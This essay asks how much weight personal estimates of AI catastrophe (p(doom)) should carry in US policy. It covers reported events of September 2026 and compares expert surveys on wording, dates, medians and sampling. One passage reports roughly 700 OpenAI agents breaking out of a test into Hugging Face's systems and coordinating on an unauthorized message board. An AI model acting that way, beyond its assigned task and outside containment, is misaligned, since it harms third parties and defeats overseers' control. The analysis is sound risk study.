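# When personal probabilities of AI doom should carry weight in public policy

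## What is a personal probability of AI doom, and how did it reach lawmakers?

A personal probability is how likely one person thinks an event is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers and statisticians also call it a credence or subjective probability. People who work on artificial intelligence use the nickname p(doom) for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Researchers and company heads have stated their p(doom) in interviews and on social media for years, mostly to other people in the field. In September 2026 the practice reached the US Congress, raising the question of whether a lawmaker should act on one person's number.

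### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon, who had previously worked at its chief rival, OpenAI, wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at practically everything. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon's central claim is that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they sound calmer in the press than in private.

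The number came from Evan Hubinger, a colleague who had not resigned and who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, that AI could kill all humans, and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Anthropic was trying its best, Hubinger wrote, but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger also called the risk from present models "low", in a sentence that NDTV printed but most retellings left out. The worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Samuel Marks, another team lead at the company, added that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come within a few years.

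Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Members of Congress began to respond almost at once.

### What members of Congress said and proposed

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action but disagreed on what it should be. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bipartisan bill that would make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress, while Nathaniel Moran, also a Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the department that houses the government's AI safety researchers, called the risk "scary as hell". He pointed to a bill on "catastrophic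 risks" he was writing with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week.

However, Solender found no sign that Republican leaders, who control the legislative calendar, thought the matter urgent. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centers. Not all Democrats were persuaded either. A senior committee member, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

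Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest. He cited Coxon's post in a letter calling senators to a private briefing on 16 September, which *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) was first to report. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for caution; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no AI company was on the list. Three days after the briefing, Tegmark told Fox in an interview that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, as *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported.

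On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

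A week later, on 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In his spoken testimony, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he guessed that there is about a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research itself by the end of 2028. He thinks this milestone would be very dangerous ("a recipe for disaster"), but the 50% is his probability of reaching it and should not be mistaken for his p(doom). He asked for much more transparency from the companies and for a cut in the share of computing power they devote to AI research, from the roughly half that OpenAI and Anthropic are thought to use now to, for example, 10%.

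### Did a number move policy?

The order of events does not support the claim that one researcher's 10% estimate prompted Congress to act.

Two months earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives the findings of an outside investigation by the research institute METR, released in late August. About 700 agents had taken part over six days, and some 1,200 had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Cotra was at the Senate briefing because she had investigated the attack. In his testimony, Kokotajlo repeatedly cited the attack as evidence that AI systems knowingly go outside their assigned tasks and that good scores on safety tests had not prevented it.

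The main legislative efforts also began before Hubinger's post. Thune told Reuters in late July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while". TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* shows that in August Sanders was already demanding that the three companies stop development. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) lists several other bills that were before Congress the day after the post went up.

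Earlier warnings had less effect. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about AI risk, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. That is at least as high as Hubinger's lower bound, and Hinton is far more eminent, but nothing similar happened in Congress. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives other cases: Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg mostly attributes the difference to the audience. By September 2026 voters had turned against data centers, which they blamed for their electricity bills, so a warning about AI companies reached people who already disliked those companies. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade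 can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the 100 million views are not evidence either way about the risk.

Reuters found that the warnings drew a broader reaction than earlier statements by AI company staff, and lawmakers who rarely speak on the subject responded. The posts probably changed who spoke and when, while the content of the bills came from elsewhere. It is impossible to tell from one case how much of that effect came from the percentage. Hubinger's post combined a number with a job title and an admission that there was no plan, and Sanders cited Coxon's post, whose best-known sentences contain no percentage.

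### Probability and odds

Hubinger stated a personal probability, which is usually defined in terms of betting. Someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is 0.1 regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The number describes that person's state of belief. An insurer's figure for house fires, by contrast, summarizes a count of past fires, so two insurers with the same records should reach similar figures. Personal probabilities can differ widely between two people who read the same newspapers, even if neither has made an arithmetical mistake.

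It often helps to restate a probability as odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 20% is 1 to 4, and 50% is 1 to 1. Odds are convenient because they can be updated on new evidence by multiplication. If a fact is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not, learning it changes odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

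Odds also show how far apart extreme opinions are. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. That is less than one percentage point above 99%, but the odds are about a hundred times higher, at 9,999 to 1 rather than 99 to 1. To move from 10% to Yampolskiy's figure, a person would need evidence roughly 90,000 times as likely if doom is coming as if it is not. Yampolskiy is unlikely to have seen evidence that strong that other researchers have missed, so most of the gap probably comes from different starting assumptions or different ideas of what the number refers to.

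### Outcome, date and conditions

That last possibility is serious because "p(doom) = 10%" is incomplete without an outcome, a date and a set of conditions.

Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction by doom, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. AI systems might take control and still leave most people alive. Depending on the source, a lawmaker could see Hinton's 10% to 20% given as the probability of three different outcomes. In an interview that Fortune quoted, Hinton gave it as the chance that "these things will take over". Lichtenberg attaches the same range to "AI-driven catastrophe", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attaches it to human extinction.

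The date matters just as much. A 10% chance within ten years is what a steady risk of about 1.05% a year adds up to. The same yearly risk adds up to 41% over fifty years. So two people who agree completely about the danger could say "10%" and "41%" because one was thinking of 2036 and the other of 2076. (A steady yearly risk is a simplification, and for Hubinger a poor one, since he thinks present models pose little risk and expects the danger to arrive with superintelligence.)

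Conditions are what speakers most often leave out, and for regulation they may matter most. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 30% if present policy continues and 2% if governments impose strict controls, and thinks the two courses equally likely. The expert's overall probability is then

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%

Suppose an expert puts the risk of AI doom at 30% if governments do nothing and 2% if they impose controls, and thinks the two courses are equally likely. The expert's overall estimate is then 16%, and any of the three figures would be an honest answer to "what is your p(doom)?" An official who takes 16% as the risk of doing nothing will understate that risk by almost half, because the figure already includes the chance that governments act. Legislators need to know how much the controls themselves would reduce the risk, which a single p(doom) doesn't show. Even the 28-point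 gap between the two courses may overstate that reduction, because governments might be more likely to regulate in worlds where the danger is visible and easier to handle anyway.

Estimates can be more specific. A survey of experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, specified a period and a condition by asking about catastrophic harm from 2025 to 2030 if companies carry on as they are now. Hubinger's post is fairly specific compared with most. It states the outcome (AI kills all humans) and the period (a decade), but not the policy it assumes. Its figure of ">10%" is also only a lower bound, so it is consistent with a belief of either 11% or 60%.

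### A spread of named estimates

The best-known individual figures mostly lack a date, and none of them, as reported, comes with conditions.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom", not defined | none | Scribner |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI | about 20% | "doom", not defined | none | Scribner |
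| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% to 20% | AI takes over | none | Fortune |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, former head of AI science at Meta | no number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", not defined | none | Scribner |

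Amodei's figure also circulates as a range of 10% to 25%. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work in the same field as Hinton's, mostly rejects giving a probability. According to Scribner, he says any estimate is a wild guess, and in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he calls extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive". People with comparable scientific standing therefore hold views that range from "unlikely" to "practically certain", and they also disagree about whether to give numbers at all.

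On that point Hinton is closer to LeCun than the table suggests. He said on CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such an estimate "is really just making a wild guess" and that "They're just giving you their gut feeling." A gut feeling from someone with fifty years in a field may still carry information, but listeners tend to assume that a percentage comes from a calculation, and Hinton is saying that these estimates do not. In another interview he said he was confident only that the chance of a takeover is more than 1% and less than 99%, and thought that nearly all experts could agree on that.

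### The same number, heard differently

In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on the technology podcast *Hard Fork* that her p(doom) was about 15%, and presented this as the optimistic answer. It was optimistic compared with the 50% or 90% that some people gave in the discussion among AI researchers. But someone unfamiliar with that discussion would have heard a senior regulator sound cheerful about a roughly one-in-seven chance of disaster.

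Hubinger's figure split its audience in the same way. Axios wrote that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with risks they know, and Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The writer Cal Newport took the figure as a threat, in an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Some critics took it as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, but that suspicion fits Coxon less well, since he left before any of his equity vested.

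These people disagree about what a speaker is doing when he says "10%", and measuring the risk more precisely would not settle that. Khan's 15% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" are similar numbers, but the two statements are very different in tone. An official who wants to use such a number has to ask the speaker what would change it and what he thinks should follow from it.

### Four uses of a number in policy

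Whether a p(doom) is good enough for policy depends on what an official intends to use it for. An official could use it in at least four ways: to decide that AI risk deserves attention, to rank that risk against other problems, to calculate a policy's expected costs and benefits, or to justify forcing people to do something.

Listening to a warning takes little of lawmakers' time. Sanders's briefing took an hour, which was well spent even if the true risk is 1% and not 10%. Even a senator who thinks Hubinger is probably wrong has reason to find out why the person in charge of alignment science at a leading company holds that view. A gut feeling is enough to justify this kind of attention, provided the speaker is sincere and in a position to know something. Most of what happened in September 2026 involved only such attention.

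Ranking risks requires more, because time spent on one problem is unavailable for another. A House with four days left before an election has to choose between AI, data centers and everything else. To rank risks, an official needs numbers that cover the same outcome over the same period. LeCun's remark about nuclear war also ranks risks, but it doesn't need a percentage. Comparing Hubinger's figure with an actuary's estimate for floods would be much less reliable, because Hubinger's figure is a personal belief and the actuary's is largely a count.

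In a cost-benefit calculation, the size of the probability matters directly. The benefit of a safety rule is roughly the harm multiplied by the amount by which the rule lowers its probability. When the harm is the death of everyone, the calculation can give almost any answer, depending on the probability used. Changing the assumed reduction from 0.1 percentage points to 1 point makes the benefit ten times larger. Economists could at least try to estimate the cost of Kokotajlo's proposal to cut research computing from half to 10%. To compare that cost with the benefit, they would need to know how much the cut reduces the risk, and neither his 50% nor anyone's p(doom) provides that figure.

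A personal probability needs the strongest support when it is used to justify compulsion. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop companies from doing something they now do lawfully, with prison for some violations, and it would bind LeCun as much as Yampolskiy. People who could be imprisoned for breaking a rule can reasonably ask for grounds they can examine and dispute, and "an expert feels it is above 10%" gives them little to examine. The bill does not rest on a stated probability, however. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, which someone could in principle test.

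## How far apart are the estimates, and how much depends on the question?

Most of the individual figures that circulated in September 2026 lacked a date, a condition or a clear outcome. A survey can specify all three, because every participant answers the same written question. Even so, group estimates of the probability of an AI disaster range from below 1% to above 60%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about AI, but a lot of it arises because the surveys asked different people about different disasters with different deadlines.

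### One panel, two rates of progress

The newest large survey is Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel consists of AI experts (computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy), members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. The institute asked them for the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years.

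Panelists considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers of the median expert, who has as many colleagues above as below:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
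|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Experts put the risk at 2%" and "experts put the risk at 10%" are therefore both accurate reports of what the same people think about the same outcome by the same date. Their estimates are five times as high under rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would reach the 10% death threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective rules before that many people had died, so their low estimates already include a government response.

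The panel also estimated the risk of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' figure for the global catastrophe by 2050, with no scenario specified, as 2%. The experts' estimate for the same deadline therefore changes from 2% to 62% depending on how the harm is defined.

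People also tend to drop the definition when they repeat a number. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* compares the experts' 2% with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it describes as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as putting the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at between 10% and 25%. That could include many futures in which most people survive. Amodei may well be more worried than the median expert, but the two numbers don't show by how much.

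### A catastrophe of a million deaths

The survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that Scribner charted used a much lower threshold. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 272 experts, who took part in late 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided their probability for the next five years among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

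The experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of the 24 risks if organizations and governments keep their current practices. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. With "pragmatic mitigations", the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. Adding the figures together would not give the overall chance of catastrophic harm, because the risks overlap (an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon fits at least two of them).

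These numbers are very different from the risk of about 0.3% that Wave 9 gives for the same five years, but the two studies define catastrophe differently. The Delphi study counts a million deaths as a catastrophe, which is about one eight-hundredth of the Wave 9 panel's threshold. It also counts $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy, even if nobody dies. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI is responsible for only part of those losses, and some of the experts may have had a single event in mind rather than a five-year total.

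Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also write that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line, which makes the headline count of 18 sensitive to the choice of scale.

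The definition doesn't explain the whole gap, however. Wave 9's experts thought that if the smaller AI disaster happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance of its happening by 2031. Combined with their 62%, that implies a probability of roughly

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

by 2031 for an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% for something that needs far more deaths, over about the same period, from just one of the 24 risks. The intangible harms probably account for some of this, as does the use of averages instead of medians. It is also likely that the Delphi experts were simply more worried.

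### The 2022 tournament

Before the panel existed, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters worked in teams from June to October 2022. They wrote down their reasons, read one another's, and could earn money for persuading others. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds.

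The tournament asked about extinction separately from catastrophe, and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The two groups still differed by a factor of about eight after months of discussing the same question. Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and a small group of general experts on existential risk gave 4.75%. Superforecasters gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, using the 10% threshold, which was more than five times their estimate for extinction.

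The group medians also hide most of the disagreement. Among nonzero answers, the middle 90% of individual estimates of the risk of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. The 95% confidence intervals around the medians are much narrower (0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters, 0.49% to 10% for AI experts) because they reflect only the uncertainty in the median, not the spread of individual answers.

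Later writers do not always distinguish between the tournament's groups of forecasters. Saeri and colleagues attribute the estimate of "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI to the tournament's forecasters in general, but that is the AI experts' figure, and nearly half the participants were superforecasters.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known survey in the field went to around 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them took part in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the peer-reviewed version in 2025. They randomly gave each participant one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

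- 1,321 people gave the probability that future AI advances would cause it. Their median was 5%.
- 661 people gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. Their median was 10%.
- 655 people answered the first question with a limit of 100 years. Their median was 5%.

This order is odd because losing control of an AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Each person saw only one question, so no one contradicted himself, but random assignment should have produced three groups with similar views. A specific story about how a disaster would happen probably makes it easier to imagine. The difference between 5% and 10% in this survey is therefore too small for an official to give it any weight.

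The deadline made hardly any difference. The average was 16.2% without a time limit and 14.4% with one. Researchers may think nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or they may have given the limit little attention. In Wave 9, where panelists gave estimates for three dates, the risk under slow progress was 25 times as high for 2100 as for 2030.

The choice between mean and median matters more here than the wording of the question. On the first question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people answer 5% and a tenth answers 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. A campaigner who says AI researchers put the risk at 16% and an opponent who says 5% can both be truthfully citing the same 1,321 answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the 14.4% average and also describes it as researchers' estimate of "extinction risk",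 although the question included disempowerment.

It is unknown how much of the 5% is literal extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by survey lead Katja Grace, says there is some evidence that the fraction is low. Several respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

All the participants also answered a fourth question, in which they assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. On most readings this outcome is at least as broad as the one in the direct question, and the assumption about machines should raise the probability further. The format is a plausible reason for the lower mean, because people who must also assign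 probabilities to four other outcomes, two of them good, have less left for the worst one.

In the same survey, answers about timing depended even more on how the question was asked. Researchers asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability of this by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

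AI Impacts ran a newer wave in 2024, but in June 2026 its FAQ, dated October 2025, still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures, now three years old, are therefore the latest published from this series. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a different survey from this autumn, in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, and both measure what researchers want rather than how likely they think a catastrophe is.

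Views have moved since then. In the panel's Wave 8, from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters who answered both times raised their average by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20. That is a modest shift for nine months, and the scale measures the size of AI's effect, whether good or bad. Wave 9 closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its answers don't reflect that incident.

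### Percentages against "1 in X"

The largest effect of wording comes from a test that accompanied the 2022 tournament. When researchers asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. Other graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

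The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Most people probably have no number in mind and produce one from whatever the question offers, so the gap is unlikely to reflect an equally large difference in the two groups' views about the end of the world. A percentage brings to mind the whole numbers from 1 to 99, and the lightning example brings to mind the very long odds of very unlikely events. Because the test changed the format and the examples together, it doesn't show which had more effect. It also doesn't show which answer is better, since examples of rare events can pull an estimate too low and percentages can pull it too high.

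Nobody has repeated the test on experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on the tournament announcement in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker, because most experts already had a considered view and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect was six orders of magnitude, so it could be much weaker and still be large. An effect a hundred times smaller would still turn an expert's 3% into less than 0.001%.

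Grace makes a better argument in the AI Impacts FAQ. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and those answers can't all be attempts to express a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who hadn't, but their figures should have been lower if reflection corrected the error. The researchers' 5% is therefore unlikely to be a rounding accident, though a milder kind of anchoring is still possible, in which people choose a number they have seen before. Four of the seven earlier estimates listed in the tournament's background material on AI were exactly 5%.

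Poll format distorts the general public's estimates even more. When a politician cites the probability of extinction that voters give, the number mostly reflects that format.

### A vote share that looked like a probability

A different kind of error affected the panel's first report, in November 2025. To combine the slow and rapid figures into a single risk, an official needs to know how likely each rate of progress is. The institute had asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were for 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance.

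Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to how the institute had framed the question. Panelists had to predict what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. Being the closest of three scenarios is a much weaker condition than coming true. In the discussion, Bouchard added that a share of votes isn't a probability.

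Suppose one expert is certain that 2030 will be an in-between world in which 23% of the panel votes for "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of a transformation so clear that the whole panel would vote for "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody would. Both might well give 23% as their forecast, even though the first sees no chance that most of the panel will vote for "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance.

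The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A question in Wave 8 avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AI can outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. This will either happen or not, so the median answer of 80% is a real probability.

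The original mistake could easily have carried over into policy, since anyone who weighted Wave 9's 10% by 23% would have been multiplying a probability by a vote forecast. The experts' estimate without a specified scenario, 2% by 2050, is a safer guide. It is a quarter of the way from their 1% estimate under slow progress to their 5% estimate under rapid progress, which suggests that they don't consider rapid progress the most likely course. Medians don't average neatly, so the figures don't support a stronger conclusion.

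### Who answers

In March 2026 Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed the book at Harvard with the physicist Greg Kestin, who moderated and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) reports their answers to a question adapted from the first extinction question in the 2023 survey. Before the talk, the median answer was already between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' 5%.

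Kestin and Soares attribute much of this to self-selection, since people who spend an evening on a book with that title tend to be worried already. They also worded the question differently, telling the audience to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded", and offered seven ranges instead of a blank space. The middle range was 40% to 60%, and the lowest covered everything from one in a billion to 4.9%.

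A second question in the same survey allows a cleaner comparison because it repeats, word for word, a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The passage of time may explain some of the difference, but two years of AI progress can hardly explain a gap of more than 50 points on the same campus.

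After the talk, the median moved up to the 60% to 80% range. This apparent jump of 20 points reflects the width of the ranges. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people kept their answer. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it, but that is too few people to mean much.

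Professional surveys have a weaker version of the same problem. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the eightfold gap between the groups could therefore come from recruitment rather than expertise. Experts also dropped out much more often (51% against 19%), and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

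The 2023 survey did more to prevent this. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", participants received $50, and 95% of those who started finished. Still, only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. The best answer, given in the FAQ, is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts did not produce the result.

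That is good evidence against one kind of bias, but the results could still be biased if researchers who have thought about the risk and consider it nonsense deleted the email. On the question that everyone answered, 58% of respondents put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. They make up roughly 9% of the people AI Impacts wrote to, and the views of the 85% who didn't reply are unknown. A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size, and a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. The 5% estimate is reasonable evidence that concern extends well beyond a few activists, but weaker evidence of what the typical AI researcher thinks.

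### Which figures can be compared

The table gives medians unless it says otherwise.

| Outcome | Date | Condition | Sample | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | by 2100 | slow progress | AI experts, 2026 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | by 2100 | rapid progress | AI experts, 2026 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
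| Any cause kills over 10% of humanity within five years | by 2100 | rapid AI progress | AI experts, 2026 | 15% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Any cause kills over 10% of humanity within five years | by 2100 | none | experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 20% and 9% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | by 2050 | none | AI experts, 2026 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
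| Dangerous AI capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | by late 2030 | business as usual | 272 experts, 2025 | 21.5% (mean) | Saeri and colleagues |
| AI causes extinction | by 2100 | none | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 3% and 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | none | none | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (mean 16.2%) | Kestin and Soares |
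| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | none | companies largely unimpeded | 89 people at a talk, 2026 | 40–60% before, 60–80% after | Kestin and Soares |

The 2026 estimates for the slow and rapid scenarios are the best to compare, because the same panel gave both and only the scenario differs. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates from the 2022 tournament are also directly comparable, as long as the reader remembers how differently the two groups were recruited.

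The two rows about catastrophe from any cause cover the same outcome by the same date. The 2022 experts gave 20% with no condition, while the 2026 experts gave 15% even when they assumed rapid AI progress. If the same people had answered both times, four years of fast progress in AI should have raised the estimate. The most likely explanation for the lower figure is that the 2022 tournament recruited specialists in nuclear, biological and existential risk.

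The Delphi figure is not comparable to the panel's 2% or 10%, because the two studies have little in common beyond the word "catastrophe". Comparing the Harvard figures with the researchers' 5% is useful only as a caution that the choice of sample can affect the estimate.

Evan Hubinger put the chance that all humans die within a decade above 10%. No estimate in the table matches his exactly, but the 2026 experts gave a far smaller catastrophe only a 5% chance by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Differences in wording or deadline can't explain this gap, because Hubinger gave at least twice the probability to a worse outcome in less than half the time.

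## What can an estimate rest on, and can its accuracy be tested?

Clear wording makes two estimates comparable, but both can still be wrong. An official who reads that superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3% will want to know what each group based its number on and which group has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that neither question has a good answer. A forecaster can base a probability on past frequencies, a model of how the event would happen, or personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction from AI.

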